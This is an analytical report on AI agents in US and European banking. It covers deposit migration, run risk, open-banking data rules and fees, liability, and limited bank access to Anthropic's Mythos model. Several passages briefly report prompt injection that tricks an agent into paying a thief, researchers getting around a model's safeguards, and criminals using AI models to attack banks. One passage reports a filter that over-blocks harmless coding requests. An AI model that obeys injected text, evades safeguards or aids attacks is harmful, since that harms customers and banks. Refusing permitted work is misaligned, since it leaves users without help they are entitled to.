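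The $1.6 trillion is consistent with either view. It has stayed in low-interest accounts even though savers have been able to earn more than 3% elsewhere since late 2022. Its owners may be people and businesses that will never move it, or people who would gladly take the interest if somebody else did the work, in which case agents could move it. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thinks Apollo's economist may be premature, but not by much. Mukherjee (2026), in the newspaper column *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, goes further and declares that the days of easy money from inertia are over. The history of banking apps suggests that Vigna is closer to the truth.

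Another common reply is that the money mostly stays within the banking system. If a customer moves $5,000 from a checking account paying 0.1% to an online bank paying 4%, total bank deposits do not change. If the customer buys a money market fund, the fund spends the $5,000 on short-term debt, and the seller usually deposits the cash in a bank.

This is a good answer to the fear that banks will run out of money to lend, but it doesn't protect their profits. The $5,000 used to cost the banks $5 a year in interest and now costs them $200. Some money can leave the banking system, for example when a fund lends directly to the Fed.

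### Which banks gain and which lose

Banks that fund themselves with large balances paying little or no interest have the most to lose. Online banks with no branches to pay for stand to gain, as they did in 2022, and so do managers of money market funds. Money could also move into stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a dollar. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) discusses banks' blocking of AI agents alongside regulators' debate over whether stablecoin holders may earn rewards and community bankers' objections to bank charters for crypto firms.

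AI agents could help or hurt small banks. Many small banks depend on local customers who don't shop around, and an agent that compares rates across the country would end that advantage. But the same agent would not favor banks with more branches. A community bank with three branches that needed $20 million to fund new loans could raise it without advertising by offering a good rate.

An AI agent could move money out of low-interest accounts if it chose accounts by rate. In Crosman's earlier reports, chatbots favored JPMorgan on consumer-banking questions and Mercury on small-business ones. Neither pattern has much to do with interest rates. A chatbot probably names JPMorgan because so much of the text it learned from mentions the bank, and Mercury because founders write about it online.

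Who benefits could therefore depend on how the customer words the request. An AI agent may mention JPMorgan to a customer who asks which bank is good, but it should not do so when asked where $9,000 would earn the most, unless JPMorgan starts to pay more interest. Mercury's lead may also help some small banks, since Mercury has relied on partner banks to hold its customers' deposits.

The AI companies would also have some power over the result. If an assistant earned a referral fee of 0.5% a year for choosing the new account, the fee would take $45 of the household's $288. A bank that paid a higher fee could move up the assistant's list. Customers would still be better off than they were earning 0.1%, but part of the profit from their inertia would have passed from the bank to the company that runs the assistant.

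### Could agents cause a real bank run?

In a November 16 speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), Fed governor Barr turned from slow deposit losses to sudden ones. AI agents may transfer deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), and 信報財經新聞 reported that Barr thought a run could take minutes.

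The standard account of runs comes from Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 million and has $20 million in cash and $80 million in loans that would fetch only 70 cents on the dollar in a quick sale. If depositors withdraw $20 million, it can pay them from cash. If they withdraw $60 million, it has to sell about $57 million of loans to raise the other $40 million. That leaves about $23 million of loans to cover the $40 million it still owes the depositors who waited. Each depositor therefore does best to stay if the others stay, and to withdraw first if they don't.

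Depositors can already move their money very quickly without AI agents. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, about a quarter of its deposits. Most of that money was above the $250,000 limit on federal deposit insurance, so its owners had good reason to move it quickly.

A household with $9,000 in a bank has no reason to fear losing it if the bank fails, because deposit insurance would cover all of it. But insured depositors also stay because moving their money is a nuisance, and an agent removes that nuisance. An agent told to "keep my money safe" might move it at the first bad headline about the bank, since the customer would lose almost nothing by moving and would avoid even a day without access to the account.

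Researchers can test this in simulations. In *Bank Run, Interrupted* (2023), Kazinnik had a language model play bank customers with different characteristics and asked whether they would withdraw their money when their bank came under stress. The results are weak evidence about people, because the model may wrongly predict how a worried retiree, for example, would behave. They are better evidence about AI agents, because if customers use the same model to manage their money, the simulated decision is close to the real one.

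A researcher could give a thousand copies of a model the same news and count how many withdraw, then repeat the test with different instructions, a different model or a different reply from the bank. That would show whether copies of one model all withdraw together, and whether a prompt to check the insurance limit first reduces withdrawals. The test could not show how likely a run is, because that depends on how many customers let agents move money, how much of that money is above the insurance limit and how much banks allow an account to send in a day, all of which a simulation has to assume.

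Barr's proposed safeguards rest on the same assumptions. They include checking that the customer has agreed to the specific action and putting technical limits on what an agent can do. For example, a $5,000 daily cap on transfers an agent starts by itself would let it move a typical household's spare cash within a few days but would hold back most of a $2 million business account. A bank that wanted only to prevent runs could choose such a cap instead of a complete block.

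## Who may use bank customers' data, and at what price

An AI agent that moves idle cash has to know the customer's balance, upcoming bills and account number. A budgeting app needs similar information, and a new lender would like a year or two of transactions before it makes an offer. As of 2024, at least 100 million Americans had let other companies see their financial data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025). Yet the US has no settled rule on whether a bank must hand over the data or what it may charge.

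### Section 1033 and the 2024 rule

Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires banks to give customers electronic information about their accounts on request. It leaves the details to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and doesn't mention who pays for providing this information.

The data usually travels through an aggregator such as Plaid. Some aggregators log in with the customer's password and copy what they find, which is called screen scraping. Others use an application programming interface (API), a channel the bank builds for other companies' software. With an API, the customer normally signs in at the bank, so the aggregator doesn't see the password.

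In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule requiring banks with at least $850 million of assets to share a customer's data with any company that the customer had authorized and that met the rule's conditions. The data included balances, upcoming bills, 24 months of transactions, and the account and routing numbers needed to start a payment. The recipient could use the data only for the service the customer had asked for. A community bank below the threshold would not have had to share anything, but it could have received the records of a JPMorgan customer who applied to it for a loan.

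The rule also barred banks from charging for access. The CFPB reasoned that banks had an incentive to use fees to keep rivals out, and that nobody had proposed a workable test of a reasonable fee.

Forcht Bank in Kentucky and two banking trade groups sued on the day the CFPB finalized the rule. After the change of administration in 2025, the CFPB asked the court to strike down its own rule, which left a fintech trade group to defend it. In July 2025, the CFPB decided to write a new rule instead.

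On October 29, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the old rule in the meantime. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) relies mostly on the meaning of "representative" in Dodd-Frank, under which a person's "agent, trustee, or representative" also counts as a consumer. Agents and trustees owe a duty of loyalty to the person they act for, so the court read "representative" as requiring the same duty, which would exclude most fintechs and aggregators. The court also faulted the CFPB for failing to consider how several provisions, including the decision not to ban screen scraping, would together affect data security.

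The court set out both sides' arguments on fees but made no finding. Its reading of "representative" could matter more than any decision on fees, because if a fintech has no right to the data, a bank can refuse to share it no matter what the fintech offers to pay. The order is preliminary, though, and concerns only what the banks were likely to prove.

### JPMorgan's fees and the Plaid deal

JPMorgan told aggregators in July 2025 that it would start charging them, with the highest fees for companies that handle payments. Forbes reported that the fees would cost Plaid about $300 million a year, more than three-quarters of its 2024 revenue.

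The bank argued that aggregators were flooding its systems. According to CNBC, an internal memo listed 1.89 billion requests in June 2025, of which only 13% came from a customer doing something at the time. The complaint about traffic is fair, but it doesn't explain the higher price for payment companies, since looking up a balance costs the bank the same whoever asks. Payments do bring fraud claims that a budgeting app doesn't, and they also compete with cards. The Congressional Research Service notes that JPMorgan earns fees on card transactions that it loses when a customer pays a shop directly from a bank account.

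The prices on the first list are also hard to explain as cost recovery. The court's order cites a CFPB estimate that compliance would cost banks up to $47 million a year. If that figure covers the whole industry, one bank was asking one aggregator for six times as much.

In September 2025 JPMorgan and Plaid agreed on an undisclosed price. Until then aggregators and fintechs had been united in refusing to negotiate, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025). "The biggest player has already caved," said Dan Quan, a former CFPB official. Several people interviewed said the CFPB would find it harder to ban fees once companies were paying them. By April 2026 JPMorgan had agreements covering all the aggregator traffic on its API, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026).

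### Who pays when a bank charges per request

The effect of a per-request fee depends on how often a service needs fresh data. For example, a fee of one cent could apply to every request, or only after each customer's first 100 requests in a month. Both numbers are made up because the real prices are secret.

| Service | Requests per customer per year | Yearly cost at one cent | Yearly cost with 100 free a month |
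|---|---|---|---|
| Lender that checks an applicant once | 1 | $0.01 | Nothing |
| Budgeting app that updates four times a day | 1,460 | $14.60 | $2.60 |
| AI agent that checks the balance every hour | 8,760 | $87.60 | $75.60 |

The fee would barely affect the lender. The budgeting app might have to close if it is free to use and earns $10 a year from each customer. The agent's fees would use up almost a third of the $288 that a household with $9,000 in checking could gain by moving its money. But an agent that checks once a day would cost only $3.65 a year, or nothing with the free allowance, so the fee would probably affect how AI companies build their agents more than whether they offer them.

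Small fintechs usually buy access from an aggregator, so their cost depends on what the aggregator passes on. Plaid said it had no plans to pass on JPMorgan's fees. Small firms' disadvantage comes from bargaining rather than from a flat fee per request, which charges a firm with a tenth of the customers a tenth as much. Plaid could hold out for a better price because JPMorgan's customers would complain if their apps stopped working, while a start-up with 5,000 users has no such leverage. AI companies with hundreds of millions of users could probably bargain at least as well as Plaid, and their subscription income can cover a fee that a free app can't.

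### The missed deadline and the rewrite

The original rule required banks with more than $250 billion of assets to comply by April 1, 2026. The court had already moved that deadline to June 30, and both dates passed without enforcement. Many large banks had built APIs anyway. They have also tried to end screen scraping. Wells Fargo and PNC told the aggregator Trustly to stop scraping their customers' data, but Trustly kept scraping Wells Fargo's.

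The CFPB first planned to issue the replacement quickly, without public comment. It returned to the slower process after receiving $145 million of new funding, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) explains that by August 6 the bureau had sent a proposal to the White House for review, which normally takes up to 90 days. The text was not yet public.

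The proposal would reportedly drop the ban and let banks charge after a certain number of free requests, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026). The effect depends largely on whether the free allowance applies to each customer or to each company. A company-wide allowance of a million requests would cover all of a start-up's requests but only a tiny share of Plaid's or OpenAI's. Either way, the dispute will probably go back to court. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expected banks or fintechs to sue, depending on the details of the fees.

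State officials might try to enforce the 2024 rule themselves, arguing that the injunction binds only the CFPB. That seems unlikely to work, because although the formal order names only the CFPB, the court's reasoning describes postponing the rule's effective date altogether. Two bills in New York would create a state version of the rule that bans fees, extends coverage to small-business accounts and fines banks up to $10,000 per violation. Banks would argue that federal banking law overrides it.

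A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would stop banks from blocking screen scraping, in which aggregators use customers' passwords to copy their data, unless the customer opts out. Aggregators would have to disclose the risks and offer the opt-out. The bill covers copying data, so it would not clearly protect an agent that logs in to move money.

### Does sharing make lending more competitive?

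The case for open banking is that a new lender with access to a bank's records can compete for the bank's borrowers. Zhiguo He, Jing Huang and Jidong Zhou examined this argument in *Open Banking* (2023), a theoretical paper in which a bank and a fintech each assess applicants' creditworthiness and then offer interest rates.

Suppose 100 people each want to borrow $1,000, and 10 of them will repay nothing. The bank can spot seven of those 10, and the fintech can spot five. The fintech would lose $5,000 on the five it misses, so it needs about $56 in interest from each of the 90 good borrowers to break even. If the bank charges the same interest, it loses $3,000 on bad loans and makes a $2,000 profit, all of it because it spots more of the bad borrowers than the fintech does.

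If the bank's data lets the fintech spot seven as well, the bank loses its advantage and its profit, because each lender could break even at about $33. But the fintech may overtake the bank, because it combines the bank's records with its own data and software. If it spots all ten, the bank still needs about $33 to break even, and at that price the fintech earns $3,000, more than the bank earned before.

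In this example good borrowers still pay less than they did at the start, because the weaker lender now makes fewer bad loans. But they pay more than they would if the fintech had only matched the bank. If the fintech had started out nearly as good as the bank, they would end up paying more than before.

Letting customers choose whether to share their data doesn't fully protect them. Good borrowers share to prove that they are good, so lenders treat anyone who declines as a worse risk. He, Huang and Zhou show that in some conditions every borrower loses, including those who chose to share. Nubank and Revolut report strong results for their payment models, which makes it plausible that a young lender could overtake a bank once it had the bank's data. But this objection is about lending and hardly applies to deposits, because an agent looking for a better savings rate doesn't need to judge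 whether its customer will default.

The best evidence on fintech entry comes from *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, by Tania Babina and colleagues. They looked for open banking policies in 168 countries and found that 49 had adopted one. Venture capital investment in fintechs rose by about half after adoption. Countries where people trust fintechs were more likely to adopt a policy, so some of the growth might have happened without one. Venture capitalists also invest in the hope of future success, so the increase doesn't show that fintechs took customers from banks.

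Babina and colleagues' British evidence is a more direct test of competition. After Britain made its largest banks share credit data on firms with turnover below £25 million, small firms became more likely to start borrowing from fintech lenders. In the researchers' model, everyone benefits when fintechs use customers' data for financial advice. When fintechs use it for lending, competition increases, but people who are costly to serve or who value their privacy may pay more.

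### Britain and the European Union

After an investigation that ended in 2016, Britain's competition authority ordered the country's nine largest current-account providers to build, at their own expense, APIs that let other firms read accounts and start payments. Those firms need a licence from the financial regulator, but they use the APIs free of charge. A bank can turn away a licensed firm only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorized access. By mid-2025, more than 15 million people and small businesses were using services that rely on the APIs.

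The British rules go much further than Section 1033 on what US banks blocked in October 2026. Since 2022 the nine banks have had to let a customer authorize a licensed firm to move money repeatedly between the customer's own accounts, within limits the customer sets, without approving each transfer. An AI company could use this by getting a licence or working with a firm that has one. British households still keep well over £200 billion in accounts that pay no interest. Legal access alone evidently doesn't lead many depositors to move their money, although the tools that have used it so far were less capable than today's agents.

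In the EU, a 2015 law gives licensed firms similar free access to payment accounts. The European Commission proposed the Financial Data Access regulation in June 2023 to extend sharing to savings, mortgages, investments, pensions and much of insurance. Unlike the payment law, it would let firms that hold the data charge a reasonable fee, limited to their costs when the recipient is a small firm. The proposal is closer to what the CFPB seems to be planning than to Britain's free access.

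Large technology companies' access to the data became one of the main disputes. The original proposal would have allowed it with a licence. Banks objected that Apple or Google could combine account data with everything else they know about a person, while giving the banks little in return. According to the Financial Times, by September 2025 the EU was preparing to exclude "gatekeepers", the large platforms that its Digital Markets Act regulates. At the end of 2025 Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the regulation.

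An exclusion based on that list would keep out Meta's AI agent, Muse, but admit ChatGPT, which raises most of the same worries. At the end of 2025, the list included Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Is an AI agent a customer's representative?

Even if the 2024 rule were in force, JPMorgan would not have to let an AI agent log in and transfer a customer's money, because Section 1033 covers only information. But an AI company with rights under the rule could get the customer's balance and account number, and a savings bank could then use the account number to pull the money into an account there.

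Whether an AI company has such rights depends on the word the Kentucky court interpreted. Software itself almost certainly doesn't qualify. According to the American Law Institute's standard summary of agency law, a computer program can't legally be an agent because an agent must be a person. The company that runs the software could be an agent. On the court's reading, it would need to owe the customer something like a duty of loyalty, which would be hard to reconcile with taking referral fees from the banks it recommends.

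The CFPB asked in 2025 whether to limit "representative" to those who owe the customer a duty of loyalty, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB reopens its open banking rule for comment*. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for large retail banks, wants it to conclude that aggregators and other third parties don't qualify. No court or regulator has ruled on an AI company's claim to be a representative. Requiring a duty of loyalty might help an AI company willing to accept one, since it would have a better claim than an ordinary budgeting app.

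### Could blocking agents break competition law?

US law gives a company acting alone wide freedom to choose whom it deals with. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), and the exceptions are narrow. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985) the Court ruled against a ski company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with its only local rival, but that company had monopoly power, whereas JPMorgan holds little more than a tenth of US deposits. A challenger could argue that the relevant market is access to JPMorgan customers' accounts, which only JPMorgan can provide. Courts rarely accept a market made up of one company's own product, although the Supreme Court left room for it in *Eastman Kodak* (1992), where customers were locked in.

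The law would treat an agreement among banks to block agents as a joint refusal to deal, which it judges much more harshly than one bank's refusal. Several banks announced their limits within days of each other, but that timing alone isn't enough to support a claim. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and banks facing the same threat could easily have reached the same decision separately. No evidence of an agreement has come out.

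Banks may run the greater risk in writing technical standards. *Banks Lock Out AI Agents and Shift Losses to Customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that some of the banks blocking agents are also helping to design Meta's official access route for them. Companies may lawfully write standards together, and a good one would help customers. But a standard that let agents read balances and pay bills while blocking transfers to a rival's savings account would be hard to defend as a security measure.

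European law is somewhat more favorable to a customer's AI agent. In a 2025 case about Google's refusal to support another company's app on Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant firm may break the law by refusing to connect with outside apps if it built its platform for them. The court accepted that a firm may refuse if connecting would compromise the platform's security. The ruling applies only to dominant firms, and few banks are dominant. No competition authority in the US or Europe has ruled on a bank's refusal to give a customer's AI agent access.

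### Security and liability defences

Banks have a strong legal argument against agents that use the customer's password. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company that logged in to Facebook accounts with the users' permission broke the federal computer crime law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. The decision doesn't bind courts in other parts of the country, and customers arguably own their bank accounts in a way that users don't own their social media pages. Still, an AI company that kept logging in after JPMorgan told it to stop would be taking a serious risk.

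If a bank also refused agents that use a standard like Poppy, it would need to name a specific danger to justify the refusal on security grounds, especially if its own tool made the same transfers.

Liability is the least settled part. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, limits what a customer loses to unauthorized payments. Under the rule, a payment isn't unauthorized if the customer gave the password to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. This supports JPMorgan's warning to customers who share their logins, and Beliūnas reads the rule the same way.

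The rule on unauthorized payments was written with people in mind. Suppose a customer gives an AI agent her password to pay bills, and a malicious web page tricks the agent into sending $3,000 to a thief. She gave the AI company her password, which suggests that she bears the loss. But the CFPB has said that when a thief tricks a customer into revealing a password, the payment is unauthorized and the bank must refund it. No authority has decided which treatment applies when the thief tricks the software instead.

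The AI company might also be liable. Regulation E places duties on a firm that gives customers a means of access to accounts at a bank with which the firm has no agreement. It is also unclear whether an assistant that stores a password counts as such a firm. The 2024 rule did not change any of these liability rules. Britain settled a similar problem for licensed payment firms by making the bank refund the customer first and then recover the money from the firm at fault. If US regulators did the same for AI agents, they would largely remove Bank of America's stated reason for its limits, which is that nobody knows who is liable.

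## Claude Mythos and which banks could use it

In April 2026 Anthropic decided which banks could use its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic would not put it on general sale, and JPMorgan was the only bank it named among the first users. This reverses the roles in the dispute over customer data, where banks try to decide which AI companies may reach their customers' accounts.

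### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose skill at writing and reasoning about code lets it find unknown flaws in software and work out how an attacker could exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The British government, whose AI Security Institute tested the model, called it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any the institute had assessed before.

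This skill can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them, so Anthropic offered the model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It announced the programme on April 7 with eleven partners, mostly technology and security companies, and extended access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

A mid-sized bank could afford Claude Mythos, but it needed Anthropic's permission to use it. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times the current price of Claude Fable 5.2. If a bank has 10 million lines of code and each line takes ten tokens, the model could read all of it once for $2,500 or a hundred times for $250,000, plus the cost of its answers.

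### The meeting at the Treasury

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest US banks in Washington. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were called to the meeting. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend.

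Regulators class every bank they summoned as systemically important, meaning its failure could damage the whole financial system. They may also have chosen these banks because many of the executives were already in town for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest banks.

Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said afterwards that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic presented the restriction as its own choice. Both accounts may be true, because the company had been discussing the model with officials before April 7.

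The Fed warned the banks about Mythos but had no access to the model for at least three months, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Its examiners therefore had to judge banks' defences without testing them against the model. In late July, it was unclear whether the Fed had gained access.

### Which banks got access

Anthropic has named few of the programme's members, so most of the evidence comes from the banks or from unnamed sources. The April entries below come from Sims, Azhar and Bautzer (2026), *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. The later ones come from Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026), Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic* (2026), and two PYMNTS articles, *Fifth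 Third Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) and *FIS Deploys Anthropic's Mythos 5 to Strengthen Global Financial Infrastructure*.

| Institution | Access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | April 7 | Anthropic named it as a partner |
| Morgan Stanley | By mid-April | Its chief executive told analysts |
| Goldman Sachs | By mid-April | Its chief executive told analysts |
| Bank of America | From the start | One unnamed source |
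| Citigroup | By late April | One unnamed source |
| Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui | Expected in late May | One unnamed source; the banks declined to comment |
| Euroclear, which settles securities trades in Belgium | Announced June 4 | The company confirmed it |
| Fifth Third | By June 10 | Its finance chief told a conference |
| FIS, which supplies technology to banks | By July 17 | Company press release |

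The list is probably incomplete, because about 200 organizations had access by June and most have not said so publicly. Wells Fargo's chief executive attended the Treasury meeting, for example, but Sims and colleagues did not name the bank among those with access.

One of Sims and colleagues' sources said some excluded banks questioned whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage and whether access should be wider. The source expected the issue to reach the Treasury. No European bank was known to have the model, but Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, said it was right to restrict access for now, even though everyone was trying to get it.

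### Requests from other countries

European officials were less patient than Sewing. The Next Web reported that Germany's central bank called on the EU in late April to demand access, arguing that banks could not realistically test their systems without it. Euro zone finance ministers took up the issue in early May. They worried about attacks and about European companies falling behind American ones, according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026).

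The US government had a large say in which banks could use Claude Mythos. Yellow's *Eurogroup Demands Mythos Access As Anthropic AI Finds OS Zero-Days* reported that the White House had blocked a plan to give about 70 more organizations access. Yellow is a minor outlet, but Japanese banks' efforts to get access also point to US government influence. On May 12, officials from Japan's three largest banks met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Japan and discussed access to Anthropic's model. The American side signalled that it would consider their request favourably, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*.

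European banks still had no access to Mythos when Anthropic agreed to explain the threats to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators around the world, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). The briefing could help regulators ask better questions, but a bank can't use it to find the flaws in its own code.

On June 2 Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations to the project, but banks outside the US were still getting access slowly. Anthropic had told British financial institutions that they would get access, according to The Paypers, but by mid-July only a very small number of banks in Britain had it. Harriet Rees, the government's adviser on AI in banking, told Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that most of these were the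 British operations of US lenders. Two banks under the same British supervisor could therefore have different defences because one had an American parent.

Euro zone banks still had no access to Claude Mythos on July 7, when the European Central Bank gave them until October 31 to submit plans for countering AI-enabled attacks (Canepa, *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*). The EU's cybersecurity agency got access in September (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

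### Why Fifth Third got in

Fifth Third is the ninth-largest US bank, with about $294 billion of assets, roughly a fifteenth of JPMorgan's. Its finance chief, Bryan Preston, said it was invited to Project Glasswing because of its role in payments. The bank runs Direct Express, the prepaid card on which many Americans receive federal benefits, processes payments for US Customs and handles a large volume of payrolls. Tearsheet's *What Fifth Third's invitation to Project Glasswing says about the bank's role* (2026) concluded that what a bank does now matters more than its size.

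That goes too far on the evidence of one bank, which is very large. But choosing members by what depends on them makes sense, and FIS is a better example than Fifth Third. If Mythos helps FIS repair its systems, a community bank that runs on them becomes safer without applying for the model. The protection started about three months later than JPMorgan's, though, and it covers only FIS's own systems. For banks that rent from another supplier, protection depends on whether that supplier has access too.

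### Should the largest banks go first?

Restricting access lowers the chance that the model reaches criminals. If each organization had a 0.1% chance per year of letting someone misuse the model, through a stolen login or a dishonest employee, the chance of at least one such failure in a year would be about 5% with 50 organizations, 18% with 200, and nearly 99% with all 4,238 US banks and savings institutions. The real chances are unknown and would differ between banks, but small banks with few security staff would probably be worse than average at guarding the model.

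Starting with the largest banks also protects the most customers per invitation, and some of the benefit reaches other banks. When Mythos finds a flaw in an operating system and the developers fix it, every bank that installs the fix is safer. FS-ISAC, a group that financial firms use to share security information, offered a session in August on lessons from the programme (*EWS*, 2026). The speakers came from the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software group that had used Mythos to scan a large body of code with a small team.

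However, the fixes can expose slower banks, because attackers can study a fix to learn what was wrong and then look for firms that have not installed it. A bank with thousands of engineers can install many fixes quickly, while a community bank often has to wait for its supplier. Banks also have to fix the software they wrote themselves, so a regional bank with a lot of its own code and no access to Mythos may have been in the worst position.

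Small banks could lose deposits because customers think they are less secure, even if no attack succeeds. In July the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that watches for threats to the financial system, published scenarios that included a gradual loss of confidence in smaller banks, and it warned of runs on firms that seem less secure. A company with $2 million in a community bank, most of it above the deposit insurance limit, might move to JPMorgan because it has heard that JPMorgan has better defences. Anthropic's choice of partners would then have helped JPMorgan gain market share and lower its funding costs.

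Community banks' public response was mild. Their trade group, the Independent Community Bankers of America, contacted Glasswing members, the Treasury and the White House, and set up a task force and advisory group of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states (ICBA, 2026). In its April statement, ICBA did not ask for the model itself. That is sensible for a bank that rents nearly all its software, because it usually can't inspect or repair the code and would benefit more if its suppliers had access.

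### Is there evidence of harm?

No public evidence shows that a bank was attacked because it lacked Mythos. The closest is *How Bank Hackers Got Claude to Do Their Dirty Work*, in which Holmes reports that hackers used Claude and Grok to automate attacks on banks. The report supports the fear that criminals would soon have strong tools, but it does not link the attacks to any bank's exclusion from the programme.

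Regulators are better placed than outsiders to look for harm. US banks must report serious computer incidents to their regulator within 36 hours, so officials could compare incidents at banks that had the model between April and October with those at similar banks that did not. They would have to account for criminals attacking big banks more often. Because break-ins are rare, officials would learn more from how quickly each bank fixed known flaws. Neither measure would capture deposits that moved because of a bank's reputation, though deposit data might.

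### The withdrawal in June

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version.

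The order rested on export controls, which limit what may go to foreigners. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody. Its other models kept working, and some early users, such as the security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

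The government ordered the suspension because Amazon researchers reported that they had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specifics and that the same standard would stop every leading AI company from releasing models. It later tested weaker models and found that several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If so, the shutdown did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its reasoning.

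Access came back in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which were US organizations (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5.

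Fable 5 came back with more safeguards, as Crosman (2026) reported in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*. An extra filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. As at the first release, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the safeguards block. A bank that uses Fable to repair its own code will therefore sometimes get the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

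The interruption probably did banks little harm. Fable 5 was three days old, so few could have come to rely on it, and they could go back to the model they had used the week before. A bank that had run its fraud investigations on a model for a year would find such an interruption much harder to handle. Changing supplier would not have helped much, since that same month OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government.

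A longer ban on foreign users could hurt large banks more than small ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that customers may need ways to check the nationality of a model's users. A savings bank in Ohio could do that quickly, but Citigroup, which has staff all over the world, might have to redesign how whole departments work.

### From invitation to application

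In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its security product, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On October 6 it opened a programme with three levels of access, which security teams can apply to join, and moved Glasswing's members into one of those levels. On November 9 it released Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2, which organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use. According to the company's announcement, the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards.

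JPMorgan therefore had a head start of about six months, plus however long Anthropic takes to decide, over a bank that could get access only by applying. A bank can repair a lot of code in that time, but the lead is too short to make a lasting difference unless the pattern repeats with each new model. It may well repeat, because Anthropic still decides who qualifies. Applicants also need a security team that can explain how it would use the model, and many community banks don't have one.

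### Who can take a model away from a bank

Two parties have shown that they can decide whether a US bank keeps a leading American model. The first is its maker. Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos and sets the terms for Fable, such as keeping customers' data for 30 days to help catch misuse. A bank that could not accept that condition would have to use another model. Ordinary contracts may promise notice before a change, but no contract would have kept Fable 5 running on June 12.

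The second is the US government, whose Commerce Department acted by letter, with immediate effect and no public hearing. Bank regulators had no visible part in the decision, even though they would have to deal with a bank that lost an important system. Regulators may come to oversee AI suppliers directly, but the power to inspect Anthropic would not let them overrule an export control.

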